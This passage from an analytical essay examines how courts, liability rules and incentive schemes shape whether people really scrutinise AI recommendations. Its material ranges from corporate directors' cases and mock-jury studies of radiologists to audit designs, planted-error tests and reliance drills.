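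### When does following a model stop being a judgment?

Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors' decisions, even bad ones, on the assumption that the directors made those decisions themselves. Montagnani and Passador argue that this deference remains justified if AI informs human judgment, but not if it replaces it, because the rule would then protect directors who had abdicated their role. The EU's AI Act doesn't regulate boards directly, but Montagnani and Passador expect its emphasis on human oversight to influence what courts require.

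AI systems have been compared to human advisers with conflicts of interest. In *Del Monte* (2011), the Delaware Court of Chancery criticized directors for relying on conflicted financial advisers without questioning them properly. A company that sells an AI model may also have interests of its own. For example, an investment bank that earns fees from mergers could supply a valuation model that makes mergers look attractive. Directors should therefore ask who built a model and what its designers wanted it to achieve, as well as how accurate it is.

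Montagnani and Passador also think that directors could breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly or negligently allow a model to favor their own interests. Delaware's charter clauses don't protect directors from damages for such a breach. Directors who knowingly use a biased model for their own benefit are plainly disloyal, but treating negligence the same way would be a big change in Delaware, where even gross negligence doesn't amount to bad faith.

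It is harder to see how a judge would tell whether an AI informed a decision or replaced it. Montagnani and Passador would look for records of deliberation, procedures for dealing with strange outputs, and notes of directors' disagreements with the AI. A board that scrutinizes its AI would probably have these, but a board could also produce them as a ritual, without any scrutiny, as Montagnani and Passador themselves warn.

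Bell reaches a similar conclusion from the wording of Australia's business judgment rule. To be protected by the rule, directors currently have to prove, among other things, that they rationally believed the decision was in the company's interests. In an earlier case, a judge held that a belief can be rational even if the reasoning behind it is unconvincing, but not if there is no arguable reasoning at all. Bell therefore finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation could use the rule as a defense. He adds that a model's opacity may weaken that defense.

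The second point is less convincing, because rationality depends more on what the director knows about the model's reliability than on whether anyone can explain how it works. Suppose a director of the bank can say that the model predicted 200 earlier closures more accurately than the bank's planners did, and that these towns are similar. That is an arguable reason for following even an unexplainable model. A director who can only say that the AI recommended the closures has no such reason, even if the model is fully explainable.

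### What courts have said so far

Directors' use of AI came up in the Australian case *ASIC v Bekier* (March 2026), in which the corporate regulator, ASIC, sued former directors and executives of the casino company The Star Entertainment Group over money laundering and other risks. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), the court found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties. Bright Law's *Financial Services and Credit Case Notes June 2026* (2026) reports that the court later fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years, and fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven.

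The court dismissed the claims against all seven non-executive directors, and the regulator did not appeal. Justice Michael Lee held that directors may rely on what managers tell them without verifying it, unless the directors know, or with ordinary care should know, of something that makes this unsafe. Directors must still examine important matters that belong to the board. LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, says that the non-executive directors narrowly avoided liability and that the judge sharply criticized them for not looking closely enough.

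AI came up because directors have so much to read. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), quotes the judge's complaint that the papers for a board meeting now resemble "an electronic publishing project". He recognized that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings, and thought boards should adopt formal policies on AI "rather than just wink at informal 'shadow' use". *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) interprets the judgment to mean that AI can help directors process board papers but can't replace their duty to exercise independent judgment.

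None of this affected the result, because the executives' breaches had nothing to do with AI. The law firm Maddocks describes the judge's remarks as general comments and says no specific legal rules on AI summaries exist yet. The remarks also don't resolve what happens when a summary omits a warning that should have made a director suspicious. If the warning was in the full papers, a court could still decide that a director taking ordinary care would have seen it. *AI use by directors and boards*, from the directors' institute (AICD), lists relying on an AI summary without reading the papers as a red flag, apparently because of this danger.

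In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber* (2026), directors followed advice from ChatGPT, and the court found oppression, meaning that the people controlling the company had treated a shareholder unfairly. The finding shows that following ChatGPT does not excuse unfair treatment, but it does not settle whether careful reliance on an AI would satisfy a director's duty of care.

The Delaware Court of Chancery described a much more deliberate use of ChatGPT in *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* (March 2026). Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio's games earned enough. By Bell's account, internal forecasts suggested that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, would easily trigger the payment. Krafton's chief executive decided the agreement was a bad deal, but his legal team warned him that dismissing the studio's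 key employees for cause would not remove the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit.

The chief executive then consulted ChatGPT and followed most of its recommendations. The court held that Krafton had broken the agreement by dismissing the key employees without valid cause and by improperly taking control of the studio. He had deleted his chat logs, but ChatGPT's advice was not legally privileged, and the other side used it as evidence against him.

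The conversations mattered because they helped show why he acted. A chat log can show what someone wanted from the AI before they settled on an official reason, which makes it better evidence of motive than most corporate documents. Minutes, for example, usually record what a board wants others to read later. A log could also help a careful director by showing that they asked about a plan's weaknesses and followed up on the answers.

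*Krafton* was a contract case, so the court did not decide whether the chief executive had breached his duties to his own company or whether the business judgment rule would have protected him. The facts would also make a poor test of reliance on AI, because even if ChatGPT counted as an expert under a statute like California's, his lawyers' warning would probably have made his reliance on it unwarranted.

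*AI in the boardroom*, by the Australian law firm Corrs, says that courts are focusing less on how decisions turn out and more on whether boards oversaw the systems that informed them. That is a reasonable prediction, but *Bekier* and *Krafton* give it little support, because neither court ruled on whether the business judgment rule protects a director who relies on AI. In his May 2026 lecture, Bell discussed both cases but based his doubts about the rule on older decisions that did not involve AI.

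## Does a careful record protect an overseer once harm has occurred?

Doctors have no equivalent of the business judgment rule. A patient who sues for malpractice usually has to prove only ordinary negligence, and in the United States a jury typically decides. Researchers have asked more than 5,000 people to judge invented cases in which a doctor used AI and a patient came to harm. For the same harm, participants tended to blame the doctor less if the AI had agreed with the doctor. In one study, they also tended to blame the doctor less if the doctor had read the scan an extra time.

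### How the standard of care works

In a malpractice case, a doctor breaches the duty of care by failing to meet the professional standard of care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that this standard was traditionally the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have, though some courts now ask what a reasonable physician would do. Jurors don't know how competent radiologists read a scan, so each side hires an expert to tell them. German courts appoint their own expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

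The test is process-based in form, because it depends on what the doctor did and not on whether the patient recovered. Dr. Reyes missed a faint bleed that many competent radiologists would also miss, so Reyes met the standard. But jurors see only cases that ended in harm, which exposes them to outcome bias.

### Accepting or rejecting the AI's advice

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. After exclusions, mostly of people who failed comprehension questions, 1,356 remained. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely used an AI system. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard dose five times as high. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment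 harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The table gives the average ratings, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

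| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The American ratings don't support legal scholars' warning that, because courts favor standard care, malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. In 2020, agreement with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whether or not the dose was standard, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Doctors who rejected the AI's unusual advice and gave the standard dose were rated slightly lower than those who followed it.

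By 2023 the pattern among Americans was the same, but the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, because people judge what is reasonable by what is usual. These figures suggest the opposite, although the second study excluded nearly half of its American participants, so the samples may not be fully comparable.

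The German physicians' ratings matter because these physicians resemble the experts whom German courts appoint. They were more lenient than either group of laypeople, but they too gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. They were drawn from only four hospitals, all academic, and probably few had much experience testifying.

As Tobia and colleagues point out, the AI in the experiments' stories was wrong when the doctor accepted its recommendation and right when the doctor rejected it. The experiments therefore don't compare accepting and rejecting equally good advice, and participants may have blamed the doctor for ignoring advice that they knew was correct. Real lawsuits have the same bias. If a doctor rejects ten recommendations and nine of them are wrong, only the patient for whom the AI was right has a reason to sue over the rejection.

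### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University and elsewhere studied how people judge a radiologist who misses a diagnosis. In the study, 652 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another 682 judged one who had missed lung cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Some participants read that there was no AI, some that the AI had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had flagged it.

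Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had missed the problem, they read that 1% of the scans it cleared were abnormal (its false omission rate). When it had flagged the problem, they read that 50% of its flags were false alarms (its false discovery rate). The table shows how many participants sided with the patient by saying the radiologist had not met the duty of care.

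| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; 1% of cleared scans are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When no error rates were given, the AI's disagreement clearly increased the blame on the radiologist, while its agreement did not reliably reduce it. Some of that extra blame is reasonable. A scan that the AI has flagged is more likely to show a bleed, so by Learned Hand's formula the radiologist should take more care over it. If the AI found the bleed, that is also some evidence that a person could have seen it.

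But participants also seem to have assumed that the AI was nearly always right. Bernstein makes this point in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, saying people often think of AI as "magic". In the brain bleed case, participants who learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms judged the radiologist no more harshly than those who read about no AI. They apparently took the figure as a reason to excuse ignoring the flag, even though it also means that a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again.

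An AI with the 1% error rate can also miss half of all bleeds. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 10 of these along with 10 healthy scans. Half of its flags are then false alarms, and about 1% of the scans it clears (10 of 980) contain a bleed, as in the experiment. A juror who hears only "1%" could easily conclude that any bleed the AI missed must have been nearly invisible.

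In the lung cancer case, disclosing the error rates changed the result by only 6 to 7 points. With about 136 people in each group, differences of that size could be due to chance.

### Reading the scan twice

In their next study, Bernstein and colleagues varied what the radiologist did. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an early version of a paper that *Nature Health* published in March 2026, 282 participants read about a patient with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

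In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with the flag, and concluded both times that there was no bleed. After the single read, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double read. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

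Participants may have been rational. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that before reading the case, they learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. Reading a scan twice shows more care than reading it once. But the radiologist also missed the bleed again on the second read, which participants could have counted as a further failure.

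In the double read, unlike the single read, the radiologist looks an extra time and forms an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment can't show which of these two differences the participants rewarded. It also doesn't cover Reyes and Holt's situation, in which the AI missed the bleed too.

### What doctors could learn from these judgments

Participants gave the radiologist credit for an extra read that had not helped the patient. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that double reading takes longer but lowers liability, and that its effect on diagnosis needs more research. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading for legal protection without knowing whether it catches more bleeds.

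Participants also knew that both reads had happened, because the story described them. In a real case, the radiologist would need a record, such as a log showing that they entered an opinion before the software revealed the AI's. Holt could produce that log by clicking "no bleed" after three seconds and "approve" three seconds later. Unless the log also included the timing, his file would look the same as that of a colleague who studied the scan twice.

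In the experiments, disagreeing with the AI was also the riskier choice for the doctor. Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

Suppose a doctor disagrees with the AI and faces the brain bleed percentages from the table, a 72.9% chance of blame after wrongly rejecting its advice and a 50% chance after wrongly accepting it. Suppose also that both mistakes would harm the patient equally. If the AI has a 45% chance of being right, rejecting its advice carries a 33% risk of blame (0.45 × 72.9%), while accepting it carries a 27.5% risk (0.55 × 50%). The doctor is less likely to be blamed for following the AI, even though it is probably wrong. Rejecting the advice carries the lower risk of blame only when the AI's chance of being right is below about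 41%. In practice, missed bleeds and unnecessary treatment don't cause equal harm, so this example only illustrates how unequal blame can distort a decision.

In radiology, the safest response to a doubtful AI flag is often to order another scan. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports Bernstein's concern that this will lead to defensive medicine, with more costs and anxiety for patients. Some of those scans would be worthwhile, because a missed bleed is dangerous. But pressure to agree with the AI weakens human oversight most when the AI is wrong and the doctor has noticed.

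*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a written liability policy at a hospital in Shenzhen. Under the policy, clinicians are liable for any harm that results if they override a correct AI recommendation or skip the mandatory verification steps. If the AI and the clinician were both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review how to share the liability. A clinician who wrongly disagrees with the AI therefore risks bearing the blame alone, while one who agrees with a wrong recommendation may be able to share it.

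### From mock juries to real courts

Mock jurors in these studies read a short story and answered alone. They heard no competing experts, saw no injured patient and did not deliberate. Experts might reduce the effect of the AI's opinion by explaining its weaknesses, but deliberation could magnify small differences in how individuals vote. If twelve people voted as participants did in the double-reading study, a majority would initially favor the patient about 94% of the time after a single read and 47% after a double read. If the initial majority usually prevailed, a 22-point gap in individual votes would become a much larger gap in verdicts.

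Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Predictions of jury decisions still affect settlements, as Tobia and colleagues point out, but so does the patient's decision to sue. Research described by Cambridge Judge Business School found that people were more likely to pursue legal action over harm in a hospital when AI was involved, though less so if they learned that doctors had worked interactively with it. Visible human involvement may therefore protect a hospital from lawsuits before any court considers whether that involvement was useful.

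Bettelheim reports that experts know of few legal precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields like radiology. Radiology Business' *Criticisms over teleradiologist’s quick CT read convince jury to OK $15.5M malpractice* describes the closest verdict cited here, though the case involved no AI. A 74-year-old man fell down the stairs in Georgia. A radiologist working from Thailand reportedly called his spine scan completely normal for his age, so the emergency physician removed his neck brace, and he lost the use of his arms and legs.

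An audit showed that the radiologist had read two of the scans in about five minutes. The family's lawyer contrasted this with a study in which the average radiologist took more than 15 minutes to read both, and the jury awarded $15.5 million. The audit recorded his reading time, which his written report could not show. Like Cigna's spreadsheets, it was stronger evidence than a note because nobody had written it to persuade a court. But now that lawyers use viewing times this way, radiologists have a reason to leave scans open longer, even when they aren't looking at them.

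An Alabama case concerned a software developer's liability, not the quality of a doctor's review. Joshua Sampson died after a clinic screened him with HeartWise, a program that helps look for early signs of heart disease, and his estate sued. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), the Supreme Court of Alabama upheld judgment for the developer on the negligence claim. Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) attributes this to a license agreement that left final medical decisions to doctors, though Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* says the court had multiple reasons. If other courts accept such agreements, developers can use the presence of an overseer to protect themselves from liability.

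In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. This is sensible where a hospital requires doctors to use a system whose inputs they can't check. But the protection would depend on what "as intended" means. If a product's instructions require only that a doctor approve each report, the law would protect Dr. Holt as fully as Dr. Reyes.

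## What would make real scrutiny pay better than paperwork?

An overseer who approves everything saves time on every case and usually gets away with it. A small model helps to work out what would change that. Suppose that careful review of one recommendation costs the overseer *c* in time and effort, and that an uncaught error exposes them to liability *L*. A safe harbor removes a share *h* of that liability from anyone with the right paperwork, whether or not they looked at the case. With probability *a*, an auditor who can recognize an empty review inspects the decision, and the overseer pays a penalty *F* if their review was empty. As before, *q* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *s* is the share of those that careful review catches. A self-interested overseer reviews carefully if

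*q* × *s* × (1 − *h*) × *L* + *a* × *F* > *c*

The first term is the average liability that careful review avoids, and the second is the audit penalty it avoids. The table shows the first term when *s* is 50% and *L* is 10,000. Careful review costs 50, so without audits the overseer reviews the case carefully only if the first term is above 50.

| AI error rate (*q*) | No safe harbor | Safe harbor that removes 90% of liability |
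| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 500 | 50 |
| 1% | 50 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 2.5 |

When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, liability gives the overseer ten times the incentive they need to check its recommendations, but the safe harbor reduces that incentive to the break-even point. When the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, liability is too weak an incentive even without a safe harbor. Abolishing safe harbors would therefore restore scrutiny of mediocre AI systems but not of very accurate ones.

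The model leaves out wrongful overrides, which make careful review less valuable. It also leaves out conscience, which gives a radiologist who cares about patients another reason to look carefully. But conscience works like extra liability in the formula, so its effect also shrinks as errors become rarer.

The cost *c* includes boredom as well as time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases.

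### When nobody needs to check

If *L* equals the full harm, an overseer who stops reviewing carefully when the error rate is 0.5% makes the right choice for everyone, because careful review would cost 50 per case and prevent an average of 25 in harm. A hospital in this position should drop the review instead of paying someone to approve recommendations without checking them.

However, *L* is often much lower than the harm. Patients may never discover the mistake or may decide not to sue, and if they do sue, an employer or insurer may pay. Suppose the harm is 100,000 and the overseer can expect to bear a tenth of it. Careful review then prevents 250 in harm at a cost of 50, but saves the overseer only 25. AI errors also recur. If an update makes a tool miss the same kind of bleed in every hospital that uses it, the first radiologist to notice could protect thousands of patients but avoids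 liability only for their own.

An average error rate can also hide a group of cases that people should still check. Suppose the average is 0.5%, but 90% of the errors are in the 10% of cases where the AI reports low confidence. The error rate in those cases is 4.5%, so careful review avoids 225 in liability per case, far more than it costs. In the remaining cases, it avoids less than 3 per case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people already put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy it identified automates the confident cases and leaves the uncertain ones to people, who still see the AI's prediction. The danger of this policy is that nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

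### Why paying for accuracy gets so expensive

Employers face the same problem when they use rewards instead of liability. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the "human-AI contracting paradox": as an AI becomes more reliable, it costs more to keep people checking it. A company may respond by delaying the AI, relying on it completely, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

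*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves more generally that if a worker's pay depends only on whether their answers are right, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. In the simplest version of the model, a worker who puts in effort *e* catches a share *e* of the AI's errors, and the effort costs them *e*²/2. Catching half the errors costs the worker 0.125 per task. To make that effort worthwhile, the employer would have to pay 5 for every correct answer if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 100 if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. Almost all of that money would pay for answers the AI had already got right.

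Liability avoids this waste because the overseer pays only after a mistake, but the payment has to grow as errors become rarer. For careful review to be worth 50, *L* must be 20,000 at an error rate of 0.5% and 200,000 at 0.05%. Few individuals could pay such sums repeatedly, and if an insurer pays, the overseer loses most of the incentive to review carefully.

### What happens when employers reward what they can see

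An employer who can't observe scrutiny may reward something visible instead, such as speed or complete records. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate the danger with teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. One teacher in South Carolina gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her rating.

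When several tasks compete for the same person's attention, rewarding one draws effort away from the others. If the others matter and nobody can measure them, the best scheme may be a fixed wage with no bonus. An overseer who has five minutes for a case and gets legal protection for a thorough note will spend those minutes writing the note.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also suggests a remedy that doesn't require measuring scrutiny. An employer can make a neglected task more attractive by removing the rewards for competing tasks. A hospital could stop paying radiologists by the number of scans they read, which would lower *c* because taking longer on a scan would no longer reduce their income. It could also give high-volume work to one person and checking to another, so that the checker has no quota to meet.

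Watching people's decisions more closely can cause a separate problem. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, considers experts who care about looking competent. In his example, situations A and B are equally likely, and half the experts are able. An able expert always recognizes A but can only guess when the situation is B, while the other experts guess every time. An expert whose evidence points to B is therefore more likely to be one of the weaker ones.

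If the employer sees only whether the decision worked, experts follow their evidence and are right 62.5% of the time. If the employer also sees which option they chose, an expert with evidence for B will choose A anyway, because able experts tend to choose A. Everyone then chooses A and is right half the time, and the employer learns nothing about which experts are able.

These experts already have their evidence and only have to decide whether to use it, so the example better fits an overseer who has noticed something odd than one who never looked. A radiologist may hide doubts if colleagues think that good radiologists usually agree with the AI, or may override it unnecessarily if the hospital admires independence.

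The US Federal Reserve ran something close to an experiment on this. Its interest-rate committee had recorded its meetings since the 1970s, but members believed staff erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts existed, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for later meetings. Greenspan had told Congress he feared publicity would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

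Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, found that the meetings became more scripted and less interactive. They compared newer members, who had more need to build a reputation, with experienced ones. Newer members used more numbers and covered more topics when discussing the economy, which suggests that they prepared better. But when the committee turned to policy, they interrupted less and used less dissenting language. The newer members' choice of topics also came to influence their colleagues more, so Hansen and colleagues think the benefit from preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

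Formal dissent also shifted away from the Fed's governors. They cast more than half of the dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, but only 4 of 76 between 1994 and 2013, according to figures in Calomiris (2020). Calomiris thinks members now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. The presidents of the regional Fed banks kept dissenting under the same publication rule, so publication alone can't explain the change.

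### Records that cost almost nothing to write

Records used to be some evidence of care because they took work to produce. Ordinary meeting software can now turn a recording into minutes, and a language model can write a page of plausible reasons for a decision whether or not anyone considered them. Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, for example, ends with a notice that Wharton used generative AI to help create it and that staff review and edit all such material. The notice may well be true, but readers can't tell from it whether the review took an hour or ten seconds.

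The cheaper it is to fake a convincing record of careful review, the less reason an overseer has to do the review. Suppose careful review costs 50, including the write-up, and faking an equally good write-up costs 30, so careful review costs 20 more. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and a safe harbor removes 90% of liability, careful review avoids 25 in liability, so the overseer will do it. Once an AI can fake the write-up for 1, careful review costs 49 more, and the overseer stops doing it even though the law and the AI's error rate haven't changed.

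AI-written records could also help careful overseers by reducing the time they spend typing and leaving more time to look at cases. But an overseer who gets the same protection whether or not they look closely has little reason to use the extra time that way.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes the principle that a contract should base rewards on any information that reveals what people did, and ignore information that doesn't. So if careful and careless overseers can produce the same rationale, it shouldn't protect either of them. The remedies below are meant to generate information that is harder for a careless overseer to fake.

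### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) recommend that reviewers record their own judgment first, give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing with the AI, and have the cases where they agree audited. They don't report tests of these recommendations.

Recording a judgment first prevents the overseer from copying the AI. It also lets an employer see later how often the overseer was right when the AI was wrong. The main drawback is that it takes time. An employer could reduce the time by hiding the AI's answer in a random 5% of cases, which would still measure the overseer's skill but would protect fewer patients.

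Overseers can defeat the rule by entering a default answer. If 2% of head scans show a bleed, someone who types "no bleed" every time is right 98% of the time. To catch this, the employer would have to look separately at the scans that did show a bleed. Overseers may also consult another AI before entering what should be their own judgment.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily appearances change when people are paid to think for themselves. In the experiment, 180 people identified objects in distorted pictures. They saw an AI's answer, then chose either to accept it or to solve the picture themselves. One group earned six pence for every correct answer. The others earned three pence for every correct answer, plus a bonus if they had solved the picture themselves. The bonus was either three pence on every picture or six pence only on pictures where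 the AI was unsure.

| Group | Accepted the AI's answer directly | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every picture | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance but barely changed accuracy. Some participants admitted that when they already agreed with the AI, they chose to solve the picture just to collect the bonus. The 45.4% figure overstates this gaming, because people who choose to solve nearly every picture often honestly reach the same answer as the AI.

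Holstein and colleagues report that both changes in accuracy were statistically significant. That is hard to accept, because the differences were only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be due to chance with 60 people in each group. The targeted bonus looked more useful on pictures that people usually identify better than the AI. Accuracy on those pictures was 57.3% with the targeted bonus and 49.9% without a bonus, though even this gap is uncertain in groups so small.

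Hiding the AI's answer until overseers have committed to their own would prevent direct copying, but it could make people stubborn. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* models committees whose members state and discuss their views, then vote. If outsiders can see both stages, the weaker members stick to their original view even when they now believe it is wrong. An overseer whose employer counts changes of mind as mistakes may likewise reject a correct AI recommendation. Employers should therefore avoid penalizing overseers for revising their answers.

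Liu and Wu's trial can't show whether the order helped, because all of its physicians made their own diagnosis first.

### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

Polish job counselors had to justify a decision only when they disagreed with the software. Suppose a justification costs an overseer 30, and they suspect a 2% chance that a recommendation is wrong. If accepting a wrong recommendation still exposes them to 1,000 in liability after the safe harbor, rejecting this one avoids only 20 in expected liability, so they will accept it without voicing their doubt. Requiring a reason for either choice removes this bias.

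Most of the time spent writing explanations goes to routine cases. Writing for two minutes about each of 1,000 acceptances takes about 33 hours, which the overseer could have spent on doubtful cases. The benefit is unproven, since asking people to explain their judgments made no clear difference to their accuracy in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments.

AI can also bring the bias back. A system that explains its recommendations gives the overseer a ready-made reason to accept them, but the overseer has to work out a reason to reject them. It might be better to require overseers to name one relevant fact missing from the AI's explanation, such as a detail in the notes on the patient's fall. But an overseer could ask a second AI to find one, so written reasons are most useful for giving an auditor something to ask about.

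### Random audits of acceptances

Most harmless acceptances of AI recommendations are never reviewed, so an audit has to sample them deliberately. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a senior radiologist audits colleagues' decisions. The value of that audit depends on what the senior radiologist checks.

If the auditor checks only whether the accepted recommendation was right, audits 1% of decisions, and the AI's error rate is 0.5%, an overseer who approves everything will be found to have accepted a wrong recommendation in one decision out of 20,000. Yin and colleagues' result covers such spot checks because they can find a wrong acceptance only when the AI makes a mistake. The table shows the penalty needed to make careful review worth 50 when an employer checks 1% of decisions and the overseer faces no other liability.

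| What the employer checks | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 0.5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether an accepted recommendation was right | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Whether the overseer caught a planted error | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Whether the overseer examined the case, if the auditor can always tell | 5,000 | 5,000 |

An auditor who reads only the file can't tell Dr. Holt from Dr. Reyes, so *a* × *F* gives neither a reason to look, however large the penalty. In a better audit, the auditor would interrupt Holt moments after he clicked "approve" and ask what he had looked at and what the notes said about the fall. The Dutch legal professionals who expected to explain themselves face to face remembered more of the evidence, which is some reason to think that people read more carefully when they expect such questions.

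This kind of audit takes fairly little time. Fifteen minutes of questioning on 1% of decisions averages nine seconds per decision for both the auditor and the overseer. But auditors will make mistakes. If they fail 80% of empty reviews and 30% of careful ones, careful review lowers the chance of a penalty in an audit by only 50 percentage points, so the penalty has to be twice as large as it would be if auditors made no mistakes.

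Overseers would prepare for an audit if they knew when it was coming. Prat describes a similar problem with investment funds, which had to disclose their holdings every six months and could rearrange them just before the date, a practice called "window dressing". Overseers might also memorize two or three details of each case without forming a judgment. The auditor is usually a colleague who may prefer not to cause trouble, so the employer would sometimes have to audit the auditors.

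### Planted errors

Many airports test their baggage screeners, who look for rare problems, with a long-established method called threat image projection. Software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this gives screeners more threats to find, provides feedback on their performance, and lets the airport measure it.

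The frequency matters because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, participants detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, they looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that nothing was there. In the model above, *s* is fixed, but these studies suggest that it falls as *q* falls. If *s* fell from 50% to 30%, careful review at an error rate of 0.5% would avoid 15 in liability instead of 25.

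Planted errors could reverse some of this decline. They would probably also increase the false override rate, since people in these studies raised more false alarms when targets were common. Baggage screeners search an image directly, so the evidence may not fully apply to people who review an AI's answer.

Yin and colleagues propose the same idea for AI-assisted work. The employer plants errors in the AI's answers on a random share of tasks and pays workers a bonus for each one they correct. In their simple model, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying 10 for each one caught is enough to make workers catch half of all errors. The bonuses average 0.25 per task however accurate the AI is, whereas paying for correct answers would cost about 100 per task when the AI's error rate is 0.5%.

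They applied the scheme to survey and protein data and estimated that it would reduce the budget needed for a given level of precision by about 80% for the survey data and about 70% for the protein data. But the reviewers were simulated and followed the model's assumptions exactly. Real reviewers may not know how often errors are planted, and they may not respond as smoothly to a bonus.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) describes how an organization could run such tests. In its example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails, and about one draft in a thousand contains a deliberate medical mistake. If the doctor tries to send that draft, the system blocks it and tells the doctor about the mistake. Doctors can suspend the drills when a reply is urgent. In nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would run drills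 only during training.

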